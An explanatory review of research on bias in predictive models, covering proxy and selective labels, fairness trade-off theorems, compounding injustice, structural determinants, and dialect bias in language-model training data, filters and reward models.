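Adding a feature can improve a model's predictions of arrest while making the same model worse at predicting offending. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that this can happen when the label is a proxy, as arrest is for offending. Modellers often include every feature they have because they expect useful information to improve the predictions and useless information to do little harm, but with a proxy label this reasoning can fail.

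An invented example shows how. People in two areas commit ten offences a year on average, though some commit many more than others. Police make an arrest for one offence in five in the heavily policed area and one in ten in the other. Two people, one from each area, had two arrests last year. With a standard statistical model of how offending varies between people, the best estimates for next year are:

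| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Expected arrests | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Expected offences | 10 | 13.3 |

Two arrests are normal for an average offender in the heavily policed area. In the other area an average offender would have only one, so two arrests suggest someone who offends more than average. A model that uses the area as an input will correctly predict more arrests for the person in the heavily policed area, and a judge who treats the prediction as a risk of crime will wrongly conclude that this person is the more dangerous of the two. A model that uses only the number of past arrests gives both people the same score, which is closer to the truth about their offending.

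In the general theorem, Y is the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the features already in the model and Z the extra feature. The simple model predicts the average of Y′ given X, which we can write as Ŷ(X). The complex model predicts the average of Y′ given both X and Z, or Ŷ(X, Z). The difference between their mean squared errors on the true outcome is

E[(Ŷ(X, Z) − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ(X) − Y)²] = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ(X, Z), Y | X)]

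A positive result means that the complex model is worse. The difference between the first two terms on the right measures how much Z improves predictions of the proxy, and it is never negative. The last term measures whether, among people with the same X, those the complex model scores higher have more of the true outcome. If they have less of it, the covariance is negative and adding Z makes the model worse.

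It follows that a single feature that enters the complex model linearly makes predictions of the true outcome worse if, among people with the same other features, it rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. It also makes those predictions worse if it predicts the proxy but is unrelated to the true outcome.

Adding Z always increases the error if its slopes on the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs, but it can also do so when the signs match. Let c be the slope of the proxy on Z, and b the slope of the true outcome on Z, after accounting for X. Adding Z changes the error by c(c − 2b) times the average variance of Z given X. If c is positive, the error increases whenever b is less than half of c. Including neighborhood could therefore make the model worse even if neighborhood slightly raises offending, provided it raises arrests much more.

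Extra features generally help, as modellers expect, if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random error. Systematic error causes problems, and it is impossible to tell from arrest data alone which kind of error they contain.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied the result to 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county between 2013 and 2019, involving Black and non-Hispanic white people. The simple model predicted rearrest from age and number of past arrests. The complex model also knew whether the arrest took place in a police district with a disproportionately high number of arrests. The rearrests were real, but nobody had records of actual reoffending, so the researchers simulated it with the formula

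log-odds of reoffending = −1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ

where Z is 1 for a high-policing area and 0 otherwise. When ρ was negative, so that people from high-policing areas reoffended less than others of the same age and arrest record, the simple model predicted offending better. When ρ was sufficiently positive, the complex model did. The case study therefore cannot tell the county whether to drop location. It shows which belief about offending would justify each choice.

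The second case study used the public version of Obermeyer and colleagues' hospital data to compare two models that predicted future spending as a proxy for need. The complex model used 150 features, while the simple one used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. The researchers then checked how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic illnesses in the following year. For every programme size they considered, the simple model selected more of these high-need patients and more Black patients.

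This is stronger evidence than the arrest study, because the data contained a separate measure of need. If such a measure is too expensive to collect for everyone, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a smaller group and using that group's data to decide which features to keep.

### Outcomes that depend on an earlier decision

In the hospital example, a missing test becomes a "healthy" label. In other records the outcome is blank because an earlier decision prevented anyone from observing it. Bail is the standard example of these selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* points out that a court learns whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if a judge releases that defendant. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives a similar example from child welfare, where researchers observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only if staff decide to investigate.

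Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A strict judge releases 60 of them, perhaps because relatives in the courtroom promise to help, and 6 of the 60 miss their hearing. A model trained on the released defendants will give all 100 a risk of 10 percent. But nobody knows whether the other 40 would have appeared. The true risk across all 100 is 6 percent if all 40 would have appeared and 46 percent if none would have.

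The range is wide because the judge saw something not in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only partial answers in such cases. To reach a single answer, it assumes that, apart from chance, the recorded features explain whom the decision-maker selected, and that every kind of person could have been either selected or passed over.

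Differences between judges can narrow the range of possible risk. Suppose a lenient judge receives similar defendants by chance. Out of 100 with the same file, the judge releases 90, and 15 of those released miss their hearing. Only ten outcomes are unknown, so the true risk is between 15 and 25 percent. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, plus 30 more, those 30 account for nine of the missed hearings. Their risk is 30 percent, three times what the model trained on the strict judge's cases would predict.

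*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea using instrumental variables. The method works only if the judges see similar defendants, so it can fail if a court sends difficult cases to particular judges. It also provides no outcomes for people whom every judge would detain.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) suggests using agreement among experts to fill in some of the missing labels. For example, if experienced caseworkers consistently dismiss one kind of report, a team could treat those reports as low-risk when training the model. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they are right, but if they share a prejudice, the model will learn it.

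The most direct solution is to examine some cases at random, as the IRS did in the audits that Elzayn and colleagues used. Even a sample too small to train a model can show how many cases the usual process misses in each group. But the harm random checks can do depends on the decision. An unnecessary audit takes up an honest taxpayer's time, and a blood test takes a few minutes. Randomly releasing defendants to improve a court's data would expose the public to some risk, and randomly detaining them for the same purpose would take away their freedom.

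Evaluators face the same problem as model builders. Their data come from the decision system they hope to improve, as D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. If a model makes the decisions, it also determines which outcomes its successor can learn from. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses this situation for loans and admissions.

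### Whether arrests overstate offending by minorities

Critics of criminal risk tools often argue that arrest data overstate offending by minorities because police watch them more closely. There is good evidence of this for some offences. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a Seattle study that found that the concentration of police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. They also cite a study that measured speeding with mobile phone movement data and found that the number of tickets varied between neighborhoods even after accounting for how much people sped.

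Violent crime follows a different pattern. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) calculated how often police in 16 US states arrested the offender in about 3.5 million violent incidents they recorded between 2007 and 2016. Every incident involved one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white.

| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
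|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For robbery and assault, arrests in these data understate offending by Black people relative to white people. The gaps for murder and rape are smaller and nearly disappear on average within states.

Much of the difference comes from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, Tennessee, police made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, they made an arrest in 54 percent, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for half of the state's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5 percent of those by white offenders, so its low arrest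 rate lowered the statewide rate for Black offenders.

Fogliato and colleagues then adjusted for the state, the police department and the circumstances of each crime. The odds of arrest were about 27 percent higher for white than for Black robbery offenders, but only 3 to 4 percent higher for assault. There was no significant difference for rape or murder. White offenders were generally more likely than Black offenders to be arrested if the victim was white, but the difference was weaker or reversed if the victim was Black. The researchers therefore warn against treating any single figure as the effect of race.

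The low arrest rates in places with more Black offenders may arise because police put less effort into solving robberies and assaults when the victims are Black, or because residents who distrust the police are less willing to help them. Departments may also record crimes differently. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. But most victims of Black offenders were Black, so a low arrest rate also means that many crimes against Black people go unsolved.

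The study covers only crimes that police knew about, and in 2019 Americans reported only about two in five violent victimizations to them. Some arrests are also mistaken, whereas the formula for medical tests assumed that every recorded case was real. With mistakes included:

recorded rate = true rate × share of offenders arrested + (1 − true rate) × share of innocent people arrested

If 10 percent of a group offend, and police arrest half of them and 2 percent of the group's other members, the recorded offending rate is 6.8 percent. More than a quarter of those arrests are mistakes.

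Arrests therefore do not always overstate minority offending, but arrests for violence are not a neutral measure of violence either. The direction of the error probably varies partly because police learn of offences in different ways. They usually find drug and traffic offences by looking for them, so more patrols produce more records. Victims or witnesses report most robberies and assaults, and an arrest then depends on how hard police investigate and whether people cooperate.

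A risk tool trained on arrests across Tennessee would tend to underestimate reoffending by people in Memphis. If its developers lowered the scores of all Black defendants to correct for over-policing, they might reduce the error for drug offences but increase it for assault. The tool would also tend to underestimate the risk from people likely to commit rape, because police arrest few of the people who commit it.

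Developers who cannot estimate these errors can still test how much they matter. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) does this for reoffenders whom police never arrest. Suppose 400 people in one group have no new arrest and a tool scored 120 of them as high risk, so the recorded false positive rate is 30 percent. If 40 of the 400 actually reoffended, the true rate is 22 percent if all 40 had high scores and 33 percent if all 40 had low scores. According to the paper, hidden reoffenders are probably spread across the scores, so the true rate is likely to be between these extremes. An auditor can repeat the calculation for each group to see how much hidden reoffending it would take to reverse a finding of bias.

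## When accurate data describes unequal conditions

Suppose a lender chooses a sensible outcome to predict, keeps full records on every applicant and labels every outcome correctly. One group may still default more often because discrimination in jobs and housing left its members with lower pay and smaller savings. The data describe these borrowers accurately, so a more accurate model will only reflect their disadvantage more precisely.

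### Equal accuracy and unequal refusals

Suppose this lender sorts applicants into a high-risk band, where 50 percent default, and a low-risk band, where 5 percent do. Each band's default rate is the same in both groups, so the score is calibrated. The lender refuses everyone in the high-risk band.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in the high band | 100 | 300 |
| Applicants in the low band | 900 | 700 |
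| People who would default | 95 | 185 |
| People who would repay | 905 | 815 |
| Good borrowers refused | 50 (5.5%) | 150 (18.4%) |
| Defaulters approved | 45 (47.4%) | 35 (18.9%) |

As in the first loan example, the lender refuses good borrowers in group B at more than three times the rate of those in group A, but this time the records are accurate. The difference arises because more of group B's members are in financial circumstances that often lead to default, and the lender cannot tell which people in the high band will repay.

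The lender could equalise the refusal rates for good borrowers by approving 210 of the 300 high-band applicants in group B, chosen at random. It would then refuse 45 good borrowers in that group, or 5.5 percent. Of the 210 extra borrowers, 105 would repay and 105 would default. Whether this helps group B depends on how much a loan benefits those who repay and how much a default harms those who don't. Refusing more low-risk applicants in group A would also equalise the rates, but it would help nobody in group B.

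### Why no score passes every test

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that this conflict is general. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and people who do have it receive the same average score in both groups.

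The lending score meets only the first condition. Among people who would repay, the average score is 7.5 percent in group A and 13.3 percent in group B. Among people who would default, it is 28.7 percent in group A and 41.5 percent in group B.

A short calculation shows why. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members without the outcome, and y the average score of those with it. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate:

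p = (1 − p)x + py

which rearranges to

p = x / (1 + x − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. A calibrated score therefore cannot meet both of the other conditions when base rates differ. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0 and y is 1, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero and does not determine p. When base rates are equal, a lender can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, though that score would not distinguish between applicants.

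Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to a judge's estimates as much as to software's, because it depends only on the scores and the outcomes.

The theorem came out of the argument over COMPAS. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (Raghavan, 2024) recounts how Northpointe, the company behind the tool, responded to ProPublica's finding of unequal error rates by saying that the journalists had used the wrong measure, and that a given score predicted rearrest about equally well for Black and white defendants. The two sides largely agreed on the data, which came from Broward County, Florida. Recorded rearrest rates differed between the groups and the tool's AUC was only about 0.7, so the tool could not have passed both sides'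 tests. Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no classifications at about the same time.

This explains the dispute, but it doesn't show that COMPAS was fair. Northpointe could have accepted worse calibration to make the error rates more equal. The base rates also measured how often people were arrested, not how often they offended.

Some researchers look for ways around the theorem. Raghavan describes one in which the software decides some cases and leaves the rest to a person. The lender could let the software approve the low band, where 5 percent of each group default, and send the high band to a loan officer. The software would then meet all three conditions on the cases it decided. But three-quarters of the people it sent to the officer would come from group B, and the officer would have no better way of telling who would repay.

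### What a fairness measure assumes

If no score can pass every test, somebody has to choose among them. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argue that this choice depends on how one thinks the differences in the data arose. Their "construct space" contains the qualities that matter for a decision, such as a college applicant's perseverance, and their "observed space" contains the measurements, such as answers to a questionnaire.

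Since nobody can see the construct space, a designer has to assume something about it. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives simple versions of the two assumptions that Friedler and colleagues proposed:

| Assumption | Meaning | What a designer can then guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| What you see is what you get | The measurements accurately reflect the construct | A rule that treats people with similar records similarly also treats similar people similarly |
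| We're all equal | Every group is identical in the construct space | A rule that gives groups similar results does not discriminate between them |

Whether a decision rule is fair can depend on whether groups really differ or only look different because of biased measurements. Equalising results between groups that really differ gives some people worse decisions than less qualified members of the other group. But if the groups are alike and the measurements are biased, treating people with similar records similarly carries the bias into the decisions. Even with perfect measurements, a yes-or-no decision cannot treat all similar people similarly, because two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

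The lending example fits "what you see is what you get", since the bands measure risk correctly. This seems to justify choosing calibration, but an institution could still adopt "we're all equal" under a second reading that Friedler and colleagues allow. On that reading, groups may differ now because of circumstances their members did not control, such as poor local schools, and the institution decides to treat them as equal anyway. The mathematics is the same under both readings.

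The first reading is a factual claim that evidence can sometimes test, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared medical costs with illness. The second is a moral position about what people should be held responsible for. Friedler and colleagues illustrate this with a college that could admit students for their achievements by the time they apply, for their innate potential, or to even out class differences. Two admissions officers could agree that every exam mark was accurate and still disagree about whom to admit.

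*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that this conflict, often described as one between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups, is really between the two assumptions. Calibration compares groups but allows their recorded base rates to differ, so it fits the view that what you see is what you get. An individual measure can fit the other view if it adjusts for disadvantage when deciding who counts as similar, for instance by comparing each student's marks with those of others at the same school.

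### Compounding an earlier injustice

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, the philosopher Deborah Hellman (2020) gives a reason why a lender might hesitate to act even on accurate data. She distinguishes injustice that makes data wrong, such as a manager's prejudiced appraisal, from injustice that changes people's lives and then appears in correct data, such as job discrimination that lowers earnings. In the published version of the article, Hellman (2023) points out that improving the data's accuracy will not reduce the second kind of unfairness.

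Hellman's main example is Amy, whose partner abuses her. She is more likely to die in the coming year than a woman in a safe home, so a life insurer that prices accurately will charge her more. The insurer did not cause the abuse, but its price adds a financial harm to the physical one. Hellman calls this "compounding injustice." It happens when someone acts because of an earlier wrong or its direct effects, and in doing so makes the harm worse or more lasting.

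The wording about direct effects makes the idea much broader. An employer who rejects Aliyah, a graduate of an unfairly underfunded school, because she lacks skills may know nothing about the school. Hellman still holds the employer partly responsible for the added harm, since it chose which skills to require and how much weight to give them.

Adding more data may not help. In another example, Darnell, a Black man, earns less because employers have discriminated against him. To avoid relying on salary, a lender uses credit history, health and marital status instead. But low pay can damage a person's credit and make marriage less likely, and the stress of discrimination can harm health. The new model may therefore penalise Darnell for the same discrimination through these other measures.

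Hellman thinks that compounding an injustice is a reason against an action, but that other reasons can outweigh it. For example, someone may leave a violent partner even if that partner's violence stems from childhood abuse. In hiring and lending, the principle might help only applicants who narrowly miss the standard. But Hellman thinks it is strong enough that insurers should not charge Amy more. An insurer that alone refused to charge more would lose customers to cheaper rivals, so a law may have to bind all insurers, and many US states have passed one.

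Arithmetic supports treating the cases differently. If one policyholder in a hundred is an abuse victim and victims are twice as likely to die, charging everyone the same price raises the other customers' premiums by only about 1 percent. If the lender in the example approved everyone, its default rate would rise from 5 to 14 percent. Approval could also compound the injustice, because someone with little money who defaults may end up worse off than if the lender had refused the loan.

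An institution also has to judge whether injustice caused the difference it sees. Hellman says it should use the best available evidence, and that the reason not to act on the difference is weaker when the evidence of injustice is weaker. She leaves open whether compounding a misfortune is also wrong. For example, a parole board might count it against a young man that his father and brother are in prison, though perhaps nobody has wronged him. If compounding misfortune is wrong, the principle would apply to many more of the variables institutions use.

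### The case against adjusting the score

In *Bias In, Bias Out*, the legal scholar Sandra Mayson (2019) shares the concern about unequal conditions but objects to the usual technical remedies. She compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. If an event happened more often in one racial group, an accurate model will predict it more often for that group, and so will a judge who relies on experience.

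Mayson separates two causes of a disparity. If the data misrepresent how often an event happens in each group, as arrests can misrepresent offending, an agency should find a better measure or stop predicting. If the event really is more common in one group, the cause lies in social conditions such as segregation and poverty, which changing the score does not alter.

Equalising error rates can also lead to unequal treatment of individuals. A court might have to label white defendants high risk at a 15 percent chance of rearrest, but Black defendants only at 25 percent. A white defendant and a Black defendant who each had a 20 percent chance would then receive different labels because of their race. Mayson argues that a system which does this is no longer assessing risk. Equal error rates require a court to treat people alike if they will have the same outcome, which it cannot know in advance.

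Mayson's practical argument is that the adjustment may hurt the people it is meant to help. Most crime takes place within racial groups, so if a tool misses more future violence by Black defendants, most of the additional victims will also be Black. She cites an analysis of the Broward County data by Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues. They found that equalising false positive rates would increase violent crime by 7 percent, even with the same number of people detained and public safety otherwise protected as well as possible. Of those detained, 17 percent would be low-risk.

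That estimate comes from one county and is only as accurate as the county's arrest records are as a measure of violence. The overall effect on each group can also be hard to judge. In a study of young offenders by Richard Berk, which Mayson also cites, a model adjusted to flag the same share of each race missed 50 percent of later rearrests among Black youths and 40 percent among white youths. Among youths who were not rearrested, it wrongly flagged 4 percent of those who were Black and 9 percent of those who were white. A missed prediction spares the young person some intervention but may leave a future victim unprotected. Whether Black residents gained or lost overall depends on how one weighs these two effects.

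Accurate prediction can help a disadvantaged group directly. Mayson describes work on college admissions by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who found that a model using race as an input selected students with higher predicted grades and could also admit a larger share of Black students. This is possible when the same fact means different things in different groups. For example, a given test score may be more informative about a student who had no coaching than about one who had a great deal.

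Mayson would rather change the response to a high score, and argues that courts and police should respond to risk with support instead of restraint wherever they can. In the lending example, if a high score led to easier repayment terms instead of a refusal, group B would receive 300 of the 400 offers. Adjusting the scores to make the groups look alike would then take help away from people who needed it.

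However, an institution has to be willing to pay for that help, and a bank or court may instead keep refusing or detaining people. As long as it does, most refusals will still fall on the poorer group, even if the score is accurate. Mayson notes, but does not pursue, the argument that a state should not detain people because of a risk that its own society unjustly produced. This is close to Hellman's principle. An institution could follow both writers by keeping the score accurate and treating the injustice behind it as a reason to choose a gentler response.

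### Measuring the conditions as well as the groups

If the cause of a disparity lies in people's circumstances, comparing racial groups may be too crude a way to find it. Tang, London and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* that fairness research concentrates too much on sensitive attributes (protected traits such as race and sex) and should also measure social determinants.

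A social determinant is a condition that policy or investment has helped to create, and that people share because they live in the same place or depend on the same institution. School funding per pupil is one example. A zip code is not, because it only identifies a place. Tang and colleagues point out that a government can improve the schools or the air within a zip code, but not the zip code itself. Many standard datasets for fairness research leave out addresses, so researchers who use them cannot study such conditions.

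The first argument uses a mathematical model of college admissions. Applicants live in a rich or a poor region, and minority applicants live disproportionately in the poor one. Applicants from the rich region tend to score higher, but within each region the scores of minority and other applicants follow the same pattern.

Suppose a college has 100 places for 1,000 applicants (the figures are invented but fit the model). It could admit everyone who scores at least 87. It could instead reserve 30 places for minority applicants, who would then need a score of 80 while others would need 90. A third option is to admit the top 10 percent from each region.

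| | Applicants | One cut-off | Minority quota | Top 10 percent of each region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, poor region | 150 | 10 | 18 | 15 |
| Minority, rich region | 50 | 7 | 12 | 5 |
| Other, poor region | 400 | 27 | 20 | 40 |
| Other, rich region | 400 | 56 | 50 | 40 |

The quota nearly doubles the number of minority students, from 17 to 30, but the number from the poor region rises only from 37 to 38. Non-minority applicants from the poor region lose a quarter of their places, although they went to the same weak schools as their minority neighbours. They now need a higher score than minority applicants from the rich region. Tang and colleagues warn that correcting by a sensitive attribute alone can create this kind of new injustice. Selecting by region admits far more students from the poor region, but only 20 minority students.

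Tang and colleagues also claim to have found a paradox, in which this harm becomes less likely as the regions become more unequal. They prove that the quota sets a higher bar for other applicants from the poor region than for minority applicants from the rich one unless

max [R(s) / P(s)] ≥ η / (1 + (1 − η)m)

R(s) and P(s) are the shares of applicants from the rich and poor regions who score at least s. The quota is η times the number of places that would match the minority's share of applicants, and m is the ratio of minority applicants to others.

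In the example, η is 1.5 and m is 0.25, so the right side is about 1.7. The left side is at least 2.5, because 12.5 percent of applicants from the rich region and 5 percent from the poor region score 90 or more. The example satisfies the inequality, but the harm still occurs. In this model, if the college uses one cut-off for each group, a quota at or above the minority's share of applicants never gives minority applicants the higher cut-off, however unequal the regions are. The theorem supports the warning about quotas much better than the paradox.

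The model also assumes that race has no effect on scores once the region is known. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out discrimination within a region or a school. If teachers in the poor region gave less help to minority pupils, selecting by region would not make up for it, and a college would need to consider race as well as region.

Their second argument uses 2023 census data from California. They divided the state into areas with at least 100,000 residents and ranked these by the Area Deprivation Index, a measure of local socio-economic disadvantage. The median annual income of Black women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle ones and $18,800 in the most deprived. An audit that treated Black women as one group would miss these differences. But the figures do not show that living in a deprived area lowers income, since people with higher incomes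 can afford to live in better-off places.

Their third argument concerns breast cancer screening at OSF HealthCare, an American hospital system. The records cover about 45,000 patients from 2012 to 2022. On average, white women in the most deprived areas had their first screening more than three years later than those in the least deprived areas, although the system used the same guideline everywhere. Tang and colleagues suggest that poor transport and difficulty reaching a clinic may be among the reasons.

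They then simulated removing this delay, with 10,000 screenings in the poor region. When women there began screening at the same ages as women in the rich region, early detections rose from 1,367 to 1,461, or about 7 percent. The simulation counted a detection as early if a woman's first screening came no later than the onset of her cancer, and it assumed reliable screening after that. Starting younger would therefore raise the count almost automatically, and the increase does not measure how many lives earlier screening would save. Tang and colleagues say they do not claim to have shown what caused the delay.

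They propose that routine audits compare a system's results across levels of deprivation as well as across races, and repeat the comparison as conditions change. At OSF HealthCare, a comparison by race alone would have grouped all the white women together and hidden the delay in the poorer areas.

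## How text from unequal institutions shapes language models

A large language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Developers take most of this text from the web and later adjust the model using ratings of its answers. The data comes from many sources rather than from a single institution such as a hospital or tax agency. Newspapers, publishers, universities and companies produce much of the text, engineers choose which pages to keep, and raters decide which answers are good. In Suresh and Guttag's notation, publishing and filtering affect s, because they determine whose writing the model learns from, and ratings affect t, because they serve as labels.

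Much of the research concerns African American English, a variety of English that many African Americans speak. It has its own grammatical rules. For example, "he be driving" describes a habit. Researchers can write the same message in this dialect and in standard American English, changing the wording but keeping the meaning.

### Who writes the web

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) cites studies suggesting that Reddit users and Wikipedia editors are disproportionately male. Both sites are common sources of training text. People who use a dialect mainly in conversation contribute even less text, because few transcripts of everyday speech are online.

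In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues used a classifier to look for African American English in 12 public collections of training text. It labelled at most 0.18 percent of the documents in any collection as African American English. Three native speakers with training in linguistics then read 1,054 texts from C4, a widely used collection of web pages. At every level of classifier confidence, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts it had labelled, and at the highest level they found them in only 23 percent. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The true share may therefore be even lower, although the classifier, built on tweets, may also miss some dialect.

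The annotators thought that 51 percent of the C4 texts containing African American English were probably not written by native speakers. Most of these looked machine-generated, and others were social media posts by companies imitating the dialect. About 12 percent of the C4 documents that the classifier labelled as African American English overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. A model trained on C4 therefore learns much of its African American English from song lyrics, automated text and imitations.

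### Which pages the filters keep

Web pages include a lot of spam and abuse, so developers filter them. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI used a classifier that compared pages with text the company considered good. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested a copy of this filter, trained with Wikipedia, books and news reports as examples of good text. The researchers ran it on articles from American high school newspapers, which they matched to census data on the surrounding area. The filter favoured articles from schools in wealthier, better educated and urban areas, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024).

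*AboutMe* (2024) used website authors' descriptions of themselves to examine ten filters. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), this research showed that quality filters often systematically exclude communities and topics. Filters for harmful content can do the same. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) reports that these filters disproportionately flag text by or about minorities.

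C4's makers used a cruder method, removing pages that contained words on a block list. Deas and colleagues counted documents in the versions of C4 with and without this step. By their figures, the list removed about 8 percent of all documents but 37 percent of those labelled as African American English. The effect on the dialect's share of the collection is

new share = old share × (share of dialect documents kept ÷ share of all documents kept)

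which here means multiplying by 0.63 / 0.92, or about 0.68. If a developer applied three filters with this effect one after another, the dialect would lose more than two-thirds of its share.

The block list also partly worked as its makers intended. The annotators found fewer inappropriate or stereotyping texts in the filtered version, though they still considered 29 percent of its dialect texts inappropriate for a model to generate. But they agreed little about which texts were inappropriate, so a developer could not easily write a better list by asking a few speakers.

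Deas and colleagues also ran 16 automated filters on web documents that the classifier had confidently labelled as either African American or white-aligned English. Thirteen gave lower scores to the documents labelled African American. However, the annotators had found the dialect in fewer than a third of the C4 texts confidently labelled as African American English, which weakens this result. Some filters may have been correctly rejecting lists of search terms. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good writing, so filters based on Wikipedia do not always disadvantage the dialect.

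Newer filters are often trained on quality ratings from another language model. As *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) describes, a large model such as Llama-3-70B rates sample pages for educational value, typically from 0 to 5, and a smaller model learns to imitate those ratings and scores the rest. The paper shows that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score enough to pass the filter. These filters therefore respond to style as well as content, which could put writers from some backgrounds at a disadvantage. The paper does not measure whether these filters favour wealthier places, and the result for GPT-3's filter may not apply to filters trained differently.

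Comparing collections gives some idea of the effect on dialect:

| Collection | How its makers selected pages | Documents labelled as African American English |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Relatively little filtering | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | No quality filter | 0.12% |
| Dolma | No quality filter | 0.12% |
| FineWeb | Source of the pages in FineWeb-Edu | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Quality classifier | 0.01% |
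| FineWeb-Edu | Classifier for educational content | 0.0009% |

The share in FineWeb-Edu is about one-thirtieth of the share in FineWeb. A collection of educational pages would contain little everyday speech even if the filter treated every writer alike, so the gap does not measure prejudice. But it matters to any developer who trains on such pages. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open model of the same name, lists FineWeb-Edu and two similar collections among the model's English sources. Outsiders cannot check many commercial models in the same way. Deas and colleagues could not examine the training text of GPT-4o or Llama 3 because the models' developers have not released it.

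### Who decides which answers are good

After this first stage of training, developers teach the model which answers people prefer. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score answers as the raters would. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. Developers publish little about who the raters are. If raters find a dialect rude or hard to follow, or if they never see it, the reward model may score answers in that dialect badly.

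Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used software to translate both prompts and answers into African American English. A reward model is correct if it gives the better answer the higher score. Some of the 17 came from a method that adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model. For these, the score of an answer y to a prompt x is

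log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π is the probability of the answer under the adjusted model and π_ref its probability under the original one.

All 17 models were less accurate on the translated text, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, someone asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. One model scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a PIN when the question was in standard English, but reversed that ranking when the question was in dialect.

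The reward models also gave the same answer a lower score when it was written in African American English rather than standard English. The effect sizes ranged from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations; researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Every model scored the standard English answer higher even when the prompt was in African American English.

Part of this may come from the translation. Speakers who checked one of the two translation tools rated its output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models significantly favoured standard English, nine favoured the dialect, and two showed no clear difference. This test is also imperfect, because the texts were mostly tweets without prompts, which reward models do not normally score. The evidence that reward models judge answers less accurately in dialect is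 therefore stronger than the evidence that they penalise the dialect itself. A reply in standard English is also not necessarily harmful. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

### Dialect and hidden stereotypes

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the models tweets in African American English or standard English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. In one set, the standard tweets were translations of the dialect ones. The method compares how likely a model is to continue each version with a given adjective:

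association = average of log [P(adjective | dialect version) / P(adjective | standard version)]

If the probability of "lazy" is 2 percent after the dialect version and 1 percent after the standard one, the log ratio for that pair is about 0.7. A value of zero means the dialect makes no difference.

The models tended to associate the dialect with words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". These associations were more negative than the stereotypes about African Americans that Americans reported in any survey in a series going back to 1933. The researchers also tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random errors. They concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing did not explain the results.

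They also set up imaginary trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had written. The models chose conviction in 68.7 percent of cases with dialect text and 62.1 percent with standard text. When the defendant had committed murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7 percent of cases with dialect text and 22.8 percent with standard text.

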